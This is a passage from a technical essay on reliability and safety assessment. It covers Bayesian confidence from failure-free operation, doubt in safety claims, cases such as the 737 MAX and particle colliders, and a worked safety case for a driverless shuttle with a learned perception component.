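The car looks safer in every condition, but its expected overall rate (from multiplying out the columns) rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 accidents per mile, because more of its driving is now predicted to be in condition 1. Popov's confidence that the overall rate is at most 0.001 falls from 2.8% to 2.3%. Under a model with a single rate for all conditions, that confidence rises to 5.4%.

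If the shares had stayed the same, the expected rate would have fallen to about 0.0020, so the worse forecast comes entirely from treating the test routes as evidence about future routes. This makes sense if the 500 miles were ordinary customers' trips. If engineers deliberately sent the cars out in bad weather, they should update only the accident rates. Wrongly updating the shares is more dangerous when a company has tested mainly on quiet motorways, because the forecast would then be too optimistic.

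Popov's model also assumes that driving in one condition provides no evidence about the car's safety in another, whereas a single-rate model assumes that a mile driven in any condition is equally informative about all conditions. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since a braking fault could cause accidents in both rain and sunshine. Popov acknowledges this and suggests modelling the dependence between conditions, but does not yet have a procedure for estimating it.

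Popov also argues that CBI is not reliably conservative. For a bound of 0.003 accidents per mile, the paper gives a CBI confidence of 93%, higher than the 91% from a single-rate model with a complete prior. A worst-case method should never give the higher figure. The 93% comes from taking an 82% belief that the rate is at most 0.003 and placing it all at 0.001. In the true worst case, the rate is 0.003 and confidence stays at 82%. Popov's broader criticism still holds, because the model with five conditions gives only 76%, which is lower than the corrected CBI figure.

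### When failures come in clusters

Forecasts also usually assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if an assessor slightly doubts this. Their model has two parameters: x, the probability of failure on a demand, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. Demands are independent if λ equals x, but if λ is larger, failures and successes both cluster.

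In the extreme case, where λ is 1, the system either fails every test or passes every test. A system that fails with a probability just above 10⁻⁴ would then have almost a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, however many there were. This could happen if all the tests were easy, or if the program that checks the answers missed the failures.

Salako and Zhao assume a 5% chance of positive dependence. As failure-free tests accumulate, the conservative confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ rises, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. A simplified example with three possible systems shows why:

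- A good system, with 90% prior probability, fails independently once in 100,000 demands.
- A bad system, with 5%, fails independently once in 1,000 demands.
- A bad system with complete dependence, also with 5%, has a 0.1% chance of failing all its tests and otherwise passes them all.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the independent bad system is practically ruled out, and confidence in the good system has risen from 90% to 94%. After 100,000 tests, that confidence falls to 87%, because even the good system would probably have failed by then. After a million, it is below 0.1%, because only the dependent system could plausibly produce such a record.

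If the 90% belonged to a fault-free system, confidence would level off at about 95%. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in the same direction. Physical failures would eventually make confidence decline again, but with a minimum failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, this would take hundreds of millions of tests. A test record that looks too good is a reason to check how the tests work before running more.

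### New cities and new software

Zhao and colleagues extend CBI to the case where a robotaxi company wants to use its record of safe driving in city A as evidence about safety in city B. The death rates, X in city A and Y in city B, are both unknown. The assessor has the same two beliefs about city A as before, about the engineering goal and the failure floor. The assessor has only two beliefs about city B: confidence φ that it is no more dangerous than city A, and certainty that Y is also at least p_l.

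When φ is greater than 1 − θ, the worst case for the claim that Y is at most p consists of three possibilities:

| | Prior probability | Rate in A | Rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is safe in both cities | φ + θ − 1 | ε | ε |
| It is unsafe in both | 1 − θ | p | p |
| It is extremely safe in A but unsafe in B | 1 − φ | p_l | p |

(The unsafe rates are just above p.) After n_A miles in city A and n_B in city B without a death, the odds that the claim for city B is true are

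(φ + θ − 1)e^(−ε(n_A + n_B)) / [(1 − θ)e^(−p(n_A + n_B)) + (1 − φ)e^(−p_l n_A − p n_B)]

If φ is at most 1 − θ, the lowest confidence is zero. The table gives the number of failure-free miles the car needs in city B to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe there as human drivers. It assumes 90% confidence that the car meets an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, and that its failure rate cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵.

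| Clean miles in A | Miles needed in B, φ = 0.99 | Miles needed in B, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 1 billion | 0 | 167 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 258 million |
| 100 billion | 867 million | 1.17 billion |

In the second row, the 69 million miles would be enough to establish the claim for city A. A 1% doubt about the comparison means that city B requires another 19 million miles, and a 20% doubt raises that to 177 million. City B would need only 69 million if the assessor had the same direct confidence in the car there. Evidence about the new city itself can therefore be much more useful than a general belief that it is probably no harder.

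More miles in city A help at first because they make it less likely that the car is unsafe in both cities, but beyond a certain distance they weaken the claim for city B. A car at the engineering goal kills someone about once in 9 billion miles, so 100 billion miles in city A without a death would be, in Zhao and colleagues' phrase, "too good to be true". A car at the failure floor could easily produce such a record, but in the worst case that car is the one that is unsafe in city B.

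The failure floor limits how much safer than the goal the car could be in city A. For very long records, each extra mile in city A adds (ε − p_l)/(p − ε) miles to the requirement for city B, or about one mile for every 99 driven in city A. Raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would change this ratio by only 1%. If the floor were almost as high as the goal, extra miles in city A would add almost nothing to the requirement, because no car could be much safer than the goal.

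This reversal has little practical importance for today's robotaxis. With φ at 0.99, it starts to require extra miles only after about 14 billion miles in city A, about 50 times Waymo's total through June 2026. It also depends on a car being ten million times safer in one city than in the other. An assessor who could justify believing that city B is at most ten times as dangerous as city A would rule out such a large difference.

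The same theorem applies to a retrained network or a new software release, with the old version taking the place of city A. Suppose, as before, that Waymo's own driving caused no deaths in its 271.3 million miles, and that one version drove all of them. Given 90% confidence in the engineering goal and 99% confidence that the next release is no worse, that release would need no new miles to support the human-level claim. But doubt can build up over several releases. If each of ten releases is 99% likely to be no worse than the one before, there may be a 10% chance that the last is worse than the original. If the original version's record were the only earlier evidence used, the tenth release would need to drive about 88 million miles of its own without causing a death to support the same claim.

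Zhao and colleagues advise against justifying φ by a car's falling number of disengagements, occasions when a human driver takes over. The number depends on the drivers as well as the car, and a driver who trusts a better car may intervene too late. A long trend of improvement also does not guarantee that the latest update was an improvement. If that update made the car much worse, the trend would not show it until failures began to occur.

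### Language models and their users

Differences in use matter even more for chatbots, because people ask the same model to do very different things. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that reliability should be assessed for stated users and conditions. The paper is a research proposal, but it cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another.

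Suppose 90% of one user's tasks resemble those in the first test, and 90% of another's resemble those in the second. The model would answer about 87% of the first user's questions correctly and 59% of the second's. If errors are independent, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 26% for the first user and 0.5% for the second. These task mixes are invented, and a real forecast would need records of what each group of users asks.

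Two requests with the same meaning may get different results. Zhao cites experiments in which changing only the prompt format altered the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. An assessor would therefore need to know how users phrase their requests as well as what they ask. The turns of a conversation also depend on each other, so 2,000 responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent tests.

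Zhao gives an example of a suitable claim about a customer-service system that handles billing disputes. A company would accept one version of the system only if it had 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. By the formula for failure-free tests, this takes about 120 independent conversations that represent the company's own customers, with no serious failures. A change to the model, its instructions, the documents it searches or what customers ask could require a new assessment.

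## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

An assessor who is 99% confident in a claimed failure rate for a new aircraft also accepts a 1% chance that the true rate is higher. It could be thousands of times higher, so a small doubt can add more to the expected risk than the claimed rate does. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) calls this doubt the "elephant in the room" of current safety practice and proposes a simple way to account for it.

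### Adding doubt to a claimed failure rate

Suppose a safety argument concludes that an aircraft has a probability of at most q_L of failing catastrophically on any one flight, and an assessor thinks the argument is right with probability p_L. (This p_L is a degree of confidence and has no connection with the failure floor, p_l.) If the argument is wrong, the assessor is still sure that the failure probability is no higher than some larger value, q_H. Weighting each case by its probability gives an upper limit on the expected failure probability for the next flight:

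p_L q_L + (1 − p_L) q_H

In Bishop and colleagues' example, the assessor is 99% confident in a claim of 10⁻⁹ and certain that the probability is no higher than 10⁻³:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Improving one input at a time by a factor of ten gives:

| Change | Upper limit on expected failure probability |
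|---|---|
| None | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Claim of 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁹ | 1.00001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Confidence of 99.9% instead of 99% | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Worst case of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |

The stricter claim might take years of extra verification, but it lowers the limit by only about 0.01%.

The formula gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023) gives the example of a claim of 10⁻⁶ held with 90% confidence, with no limit on the risk if the claim is false. The risk per flight could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.1. The aircraft may be as safe as its makers say, but the assessor does not know enough to rule out the higher figure.

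### Claims with nothing to fall back on

An earlier version of the formula comes from Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*. They write y for the claimed bound and x for the doubt about it, and assume that a system whose claim is false fails every time. The limit becomes

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

Bloomfield and colleagues used the formula to examine a habit they had seen in real safety cases. An assessor who needs to claim 10⁻³ failures per demand collects strong evidence for 10⁻⁴, then treats 10⁻³ as certain. Under the formula, this is justified only if the assessor is at least 99.91% confident in the 10⁻⁴ claim, because the probability that the claim is wrong plus 10⁻⁴ must not exceed 10⁻³. For a requirement of 10⁻⁵, the assessor would need more than 99.999% confidence. They doubted that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe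 them if they did.

For a requirement of 10⁻⁹, the doubt has to be smaller than one in a billion. An assessor with evidence for 10⁻¹⁰ would need to be 99.99999991% confident in it, which means that, on average, fewer than one in a billion safety arguments of the same quality could be wrong.

Doubt matters even without the extreme assumption that a false claim means certain failure. If an expert's best guess is a failure probability of 0.003, the true value can be lower by at most 0.003 but higher by much more, so uncertainty raises the average above the best guess. Bloomfield and colleagues model this with a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail towards high values. If its peak is at 0.003 and the expert is 67% confident that the true value is below 0.01, the average is 0.01.

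They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three had serious doubts and gave very high failure probabilities. The others were about 90% confident that the probability was below 0.01, yet their average for that probability was about 0.01. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that when a claim rests mainly on expert judgement and on having followed a standard, assessors should weaken it by a factor of about 100.

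### Particle colliders

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to scientific estimates of very unlikely disasters. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

A scientific report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability of disaster is just over one in a million.

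Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of the time did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them, which is a rough guide to how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic.

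Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started running in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

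The case for RHIC's safety had a flaw. The case relied partly on the fact that the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see much the same evidence even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

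The corrected limit was 2,000 times lower than the original one, which shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, P(X | ¬A), may be tiny, and Ord and colleagues accept that it is the hardest number to estimate. They calculate how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the world's population is 6.5 billion, the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a one in 10,000 chance of a flawed argument, P(X | ¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume such a low figure without a further argument.

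Many physicists would call 0.15% absurdly high, since there was no positive evidence that a collider could destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the LHC, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure can describe the risk only if the physics is right. The case for taking such doubt seriously is stronger for aircraft and cars, which everyone knows can kill people.

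### How safe operation lowers the limit

A false claim about an aircraft becomes less worrying as flights pass without an accident. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, calculate how quickly the limit falls. As in the calculations for staged deployment, the worst case lies between a very bad system and a nearly perfect one. After n demands without a failure, it is a failure probability of about 1/n, which gives the system a 37% chance of having survived so far. When n is large, their result simplifies to

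limit ≈ q_L + 0.37 × (1 − p_L) / (p_L × n)

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ per demand, but can set no limit on it if that claim is wrong. Before operation, the expected failure probability could be as high as 0.2. After 1,000 demands without a failure, it is at most about 10⁻⁴. Lowering that limit to 2 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 9,200 failure-free demands, because the part of the limit due to doubt about the claim falls only in inverse proportion to the number of demands.

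Suppose a safety argument gives 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per flight. About 3.7 million flights without a failure would then lower the upper limit on the probability of failure per flight to 2 × 10⁻⁹, because the flights only have to rule out serious errors in the argument. A classical test, which ignores prior confidence, would need three billion failure-free flights to support the 10⁻⁹ claim with 95% confidence.

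As with the earlier worst-case calculations, no amount of safe operation brings the limit below the claimed bound unless the assessor has some confidence that the software is fault-free. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident in a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the limit is 5.04 × 10⁻⁴. If the 99% includes a 90% probability that the software is fault-free, the limit after the same 1,000 demands is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. In a real machine, hardware failures would still keep the limit above the failure floor.

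### Fallback claims

The first flights are the hardest to justify because there is no operating record. A fallback claim helps at this stage. This is a weaker claim, such as the 10⁻³ in the first example, that the assessor can still defend if the main claim turns out to be false. The table compares the effect of adding a fallback with the effect of making the main claim much stricter. The assessor is 99% confident in the main claim in every case, and certain of the fallback where there is one.

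| Flights without an accident | Claim of 10⁻⁹, no fallback | Claim of 10⁻⁹, fallback of 10⁻³ | Claim of 10⁻¹², no fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 million | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 million | 1.04 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The fallback makes the limit for the first flight a thousand times lower. It stops helping after about 1,000 flights, because by then the flights themselves have made a failure probability above 10⁻³ unlikely. The stricter claim makes no visible difference until about a million flights.

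Safety analyses often contain material that would support a fallback claim of, say, 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim of 10⁻⁷ were wrong. This material would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, yet regulators like to see it. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) explains this preference by the value of fallback claims, and Strigini thinks the regulators are right. According to *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025), evidence for even modest fallback claims can improve the limit in early operation.

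An assessor can chain several fallbacks. Suppose that, if the claim of 10⁻⁹ is false, the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵ and certain that it is at most 10⁻³. The limit for the first flight is then about 0.01 × (0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³), or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is about a ninth of the limit with the single fallback.

The LHC study that Mangano co-wrote has this structure, as Ord and colleagues point out. Its first argument is that any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones on Earth. If that is wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

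A fallback is useful only if it still holds when a mistake invalidates the main claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider two separate arguments for one claim. If each alone gave 90% confidence and they were independent, together they would give 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think such independence is unlikely, as it is for separately written programs.

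An assessor might want a second argument of a different kind. Suppose a failure-free test gives 99% confidence in a claim, provided that the test cases represent real use. If the assessor is only 99% sure that they do, and assumes that the claim is false otherwise, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can remove the original 1% but not the added 1%. A mathematical proof might help because it doesn't depend on the choice of test cases, though it has assumptions of its own.

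### How often safety claims have been wrong

The best-known recent example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that the pilots, who were the fallback if MCAS went wrong, would recognise this and respond correctly, but the NTSB found that the crews did not respond as assumed. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, but Business Jet Traveler reports that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator.

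After the first crash, the FAA made a new estimate that the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if Boeing did not change MCAS, according to Good Morning America. A US House of Representatives hearing record dates the estimate to 3 December 2018. It works out to an average of one crash every three years, or about an 8% chance of another crash within three months. The second crash happened within that time. That may have been bad luck, but the new estimate may also have been too low.

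Other claims have been wrong by far more. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, even though it came from one of the most careful development programmes of its time. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a NASA figure of more than $1,000 per line for producing and checking Shuttle code, and say that the code still contained many faults. The first Ariane 5, which exploded in June 1996, was certain to fail. Ord and colleagues attribute the explosion to leftover code that triggered a cascade of failures. Bishop and colleagues give the Fukushima nuclear plant as an example of how badly wrong an assessment can be.

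These cases show that approved claims can be false, but not how often. Estimating that would also require counting the claims that held up. Regulators issue airworthiness directives when they find a dangerous flaw in an approved aircraft, as in the A320 recall, and these directives are a possible source of data. In June 2025 Strigini listed an analysis of them as a future report.

The directives are hard to interpret. *Bursting the anti formal methods bubble* (Bishop, 2017), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes Bishop's search through FAA directives some years earlier. Very few mentioned software, but many concerned equipment that depends heavily on it, such as autopilots, and Bishop concluded that software faults might have prompted some of them. *Looking for information about safety-critical software faults in road vehicles* (Ladkin, 2018) cautions that engineers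 often correct other kinds of design problems by changing the software, because that is easiest.

Even perfect records might not justify high confidence. By the formula for failure-free tests, it would take about 300 comparable systems with no false claims to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of approved claims are true. Few industries have approved that many comparable designs.

There is also little evidence about how high the failure rate is likely to be when a claim is false. Suppose the 737 MAX fleet had made half a million flights by the second crash, which gives a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per flight. If this is the worst case instead of 10⁻³, a 1% doubt about a claim of 10⁻⁹ gives a limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. This is still 40 times the claim, but 250 times lower than the 10⁻⁵ in Bishop and colleagues' example. One aircraft type cannot establish a worst case, and Ariane 5 was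 far worse. But rockets do not go through the same certification as airliners, so 10⁻³ may be very pessimistic for a new airliner.

### Objections to the limit

Nobody can measure a 1% chance that an argument is wrong, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat confidence as a subjective probability. Such a number can still rest on evidence. For example, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

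The conclusion also holds under large changes in the numbers. With a claim of 10⁻⁹ and a fallback of 10⁻³, confidence between 90% and 99.9% gives a limit between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. The limit falls to 2 × 10⁻⁹ only if the doubt is one in a million. An assessor who leaves doubt out of the calculation has in effect set it to zero, which is harder to defend than 1%. The objection is stronger against q_H, because the limit is proportional to it and there is very little evidence about its value.

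Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their approach is mistaken and the one in a billion estimate should stand, the remaining 10% raises the overall probability to about one in ten million. They also consider the objection that a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the risk. It might have, but correcting an estimate that is already close to zero can raise it far more than lower it.

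Another objection is that regulators already allow for mistakes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the industry monitors aircraft in service through incident reports and fleet-wide trends, and issues mandatory software updates. Bishop and colleagues approve of such precautions, and of deploying new systems gradually. But they object that the official risk figure still treats the claim as true, so decision makers cannot use it to judge whether the precautions are enough. The precautions may not be enough, since the FAA had its new risk estimate for the 737 MAX three months before the second crash.

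In their slides, Bishop and colleagues suggest that this fiction may persist because nobody wants to defend "gambling with people's lives". People may accept that a safe aircraft has a small probability of crashing, but they are uneasy when that probability is itself uncertain. Bishop and colleagues also suggest that the fiction may prevent some kinds of corruption in the approval process, though it encourages others.

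The most serious objection is that aviation is much safer than these calculations seem to imply. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) considers a worldwide fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, with 100 critical systems on each aircraft. If testing can show only that each system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, there could be 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40, from all causes.

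However, a good record does not contradict an upper limit. Suppose that 100 new aircraft types each make 1,000 flights, that 99 are as safe as claimed, and that one has a failure probability of 10⁻³ per flight. The average failure probability over all the flights is 10⁻⁵, but there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 types has an accident. Aviation's record also comes mostly from types that have been in service for years, while the limit is highest for new types.

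Bishop's own explanation is that most software failures do not cause accidents, and that engineers repair the faults they reveal. If N is the number of dangerous faults, p_acc the chance that a failure causes an accident, and p_fix the chance that engineers successfully repair the fault after a failure, then the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

N × p_acc / p_fix

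With one fault, a 10% chance of repair after each failure and a 0.1% chance that a failure causes an accident, the fleet will have an average of ten failures but only 0.01 accidents. The expected number of accidents does not depend on the failure rate, because a fault that causes frequent failures also gets repaired sooner. This assumes that the fleet stays on the ground during each repair attempt. If it keeps flying and each attempt takes three months, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles in Bishop's example, to 0.021.

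This helps explain how aviation can be so safe even though nobody can prove its failure rates in advance. The argument depends on most failures being survivable and on investigators being able to find the cause afterwards. It limits only the total number of accidents over the fleet's lifetime, and Bishop acknowledges that the first users could face a higher risk than later ones.

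## Writing the safety case for a learned component

A safety case for a driverless shuttle has to combine hardware failures, mistakes by a neural network and the chance that the whole analysis is wrong. One workable procedure is:

1. State the target and its unit.
2. Subtract the rate of dangerous hardware failures.
3. Divide the rest among the learned component, its monitor and the environment.
4. Give evidence for each share.
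5. State the remaining doubt separately.
6. Limit early operation.
7. Decide in advance which observations would withdraw the claim.

The numbers below are for an invented shuttle on a fixed campus route.

### Dividing up the target

The shuttle's target is at most 10⁻⁷ mishaps per hour, or one per ten million hours. A mishap here is a collision that seriously injures someone and is caused by a failure of the shuttle. A lorry running into the parked shuttle would not count.

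The failure floor of the hardware is 10⁻⁸ per hour, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁸ of the 10⁻⁷ target for everything else. If the floor were above 10⁻⁷, the system would miss the target whatever software it used. Strictly, a safety case should subtract a rate that the hardware is unlikely to exceed, but the example uses 10⁻⁸ for that rate as well.

The shuttle meets 0.1 hazards an hour, such as a person stepping into its path. Its learned perception misses 10⁻³ of them, and a separate monitor misses 10⁻² of those. If every hazard that both miss leads to a mishap, the rate is

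0.1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Including hardware failures, the total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, about ten times the target. Hardware that failed a tenth as often would lower the total by less than 1%. A monitor that missed a tenth as many hazards would lower it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is still slightly above the target because hardware failures would no longer be negligible.

Third, the developers can change the environment. If fences along most of the route made hazards ten times rarer, a monitor only twice as good would be enough. Missed hazards would then cause 5 × 10⁻⁸ mishaps per hour, and the total of 6 × 10⁻⁸ would leave some margin.

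### Evidence for each share

The hazard rate is the easiest number to measure. In 10,000 hours with a safety driver on board, the original shuttle would meet about 1,000 hazards, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6%.

To show with 95% confidence that the perception system misses at most 10⁻³ of hazards, the developers need it to detect about 3,000 representative hazards without a miss. Encountering that many on the route would take 30,000 hours. They could stage hazards on a test track much faster, but would then have to show that the staged hazards are as hard to detect as real ones.

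The monitor's 10⁻² is the hardest figure to support, because it applies only to hazards that perception has missed. These occur once in 10,000 hours, so collecting the 300 needed for a failure-free test would take three million hours. Testers could instead switch perception off and try the monitor on ordinary hazards, but this would underestimate the monitor's failure rate if fog or low sun impairs both the monitor and perception. If the monitor misses 1% of all hazards but half of those that perception misses, the mishap rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, fifty times the calculated figure.

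If the developers are 95% confident in each of the three numbers, they can be sure of only 85% confidence in all three together. To reach 95% overall, they need about 98.3% confidence in each, which raises the number of hazards in the perception test from 3,000 to about 4,100.

### Doubt and the first 10,000 hours

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the analysis of the original shuttle and has a fallback claim of 10⁻⁴ mishaps per hour. The fallback would hold even if perception missed one hazard in ten, provided that the monitor worked as claimed. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an upper limit on the expected rate:

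0.95 × 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

About five-sixths of this comes from the 5% doubt. The table shows what would lower it, in mishaps per million hours.

| Change | From the analysed rate | From doubt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Perception ten times better | 0.10 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Confidence of 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Hazards ten times rarer | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
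| Hazards ten times rarer, confidence of 99% | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Improving perception hardly helps, because the fallback already allows for perception being much worse than claimed. Fences lower both terms. The fallback drops to 10⁻⁵ because even a bad perception system causes fewer mishaps when fewer people step in front of the shuttle.

The expected rate in every row is still above the target of 0.1 per million hours, so a regulator who applied the target to that rate from the first day would reject them all. It is more practical to apply the target to the claim, at a stated confidence, and use the expected rate to decide how much the shuttle may run at first.

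The original shuttle's expected number of mishaps in a first stage of 10,000 hours would be 0.06, of which 0.05 is due to doubt. A regulator willing to accept only 0.01 expected mishaps would have to stop the shuttle after about 1,700 hours. If 10,000 hours passed without a mishap, the limit on the expected rate would fall by half, to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. After 100,000 hours without a mishap, it would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Nearly all of that would come from the analysed rate, so improving perception would become worthwhile.

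### Observations that would withdraw the claim

A shuttle that met its target would have a 0.1% chance of a mishap in the first 10,000 hours, so the claim should be withdrawn if one occurs in that time. A clean record is only weak evidence for the claim, since even a shuttle at the fallback rate would have a 37% chance of one.

More frequent events give an earlier warning. On the original figures, the monitor should catch about one hazard every 10,000 hours that perception missed. If the analysis were right, there would be only a 2% chance of the monitor catching four or more in that time. The monitor should miss about ten of the 1,000 hazards that perception sees, and 20 or more misses would also cast doubt on the analysis. Hazards that both miss usually leave no trace unless the shuttle hits someone, so people would also have to review a sample of the recordings.

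Some changes should suspend the claim even if nothing has gone wrong. Retraining the network, fitting a new camera or diverting the route through a car park all make the earlier figures uncertain.

### An argument for the neural network

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a way to support a number such as perception's 10⁻³. They define the network's error as

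G = Σ 1[network's answer ≠ true answer] × Op(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and Op(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. G is therefore the network's probability of failure per demand.

Evidence from development first gives some prior confidence that G is below a stated value. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) then uses failure-free operation to raise that confidence. During development, the developers try to eliminate the error from the choice of network and from imperfect training. The Bayes error would remain, so the equivalent here of "possibly perfect" software is a network that makes only the mistakes that no classifier could avoid.

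Zhao and colleagues show how a formal proof could supply the prior confidence. For example, suppose each input is a point on a line, and a verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same within a zone around some of the points. If these zones cover all but a fraction ε of the line, the answers in them are correct, and every input is equally likely, then G is at most ε. The verifier may contain a mistake, or two inputs in one zone may have different true answers, so the assessor holds the result with confidence θ instead of certainty.

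For the shuttle, a θ of 90% in a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ would reduce the test for the 10⁻³ claim from 3,000 hazards to about 830, saving more than 20,000 hours of driving.

This approach is difficult to extend from a line to camera images. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 256 possible values. A zone extending one step up or down in each number around an image covers about 10⁻⁵⁹³² of all possible images, so no practical number of proofs, each covering one zone, could cover a useful fraction. Real images are a tiny part of that space, which helps, but the assessor must then know how likely each kind of image is in service. Zhao and colleagues assume equal likelihood only for illustration.

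Later work from the same group addresses this by dividing the input space into small cells and estimating how often inputs from each cell occur in use and how often the network errs on them. The result depends on those estimates, which are weakest for rare conditions. Researchers from the group have become less hopeful about perfection, and two of them contributed to the sceptical 2023 paper by Bensalem and colleagues.

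The 2020 paper identifies other gaps that are harder to close. Nobody has quantified how most development activities, such as careful data collection, affect the error rate. θ still depends on expert judgement or on records of similar networks, and few such records exist. The argument assumes that neither the network nor the mix of inputs changes in service. It also takes the required failure rate as given, though deriving one for a network that works alongside a second channel is an open problem.

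### Assurance in the network or in its guards

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to assuring a system that contains machine learning. The trustworthiness perspective relies on evidence about the learned part, such as careful training and testing, while the dependability perspective relies on simpler systems that guard it. They describe a spectrum between the two, according to how much the safety case relies on the learned part, and compare the dependability perspective to the way engineers use bought-in software of unknown quality.

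The shuttle example shows what each extreme would require. The shuttle encounters 0.1 hazards per hour, and its budget after allowing for hardware failures is 9 × 10⁻⁸ mishaps per hour.

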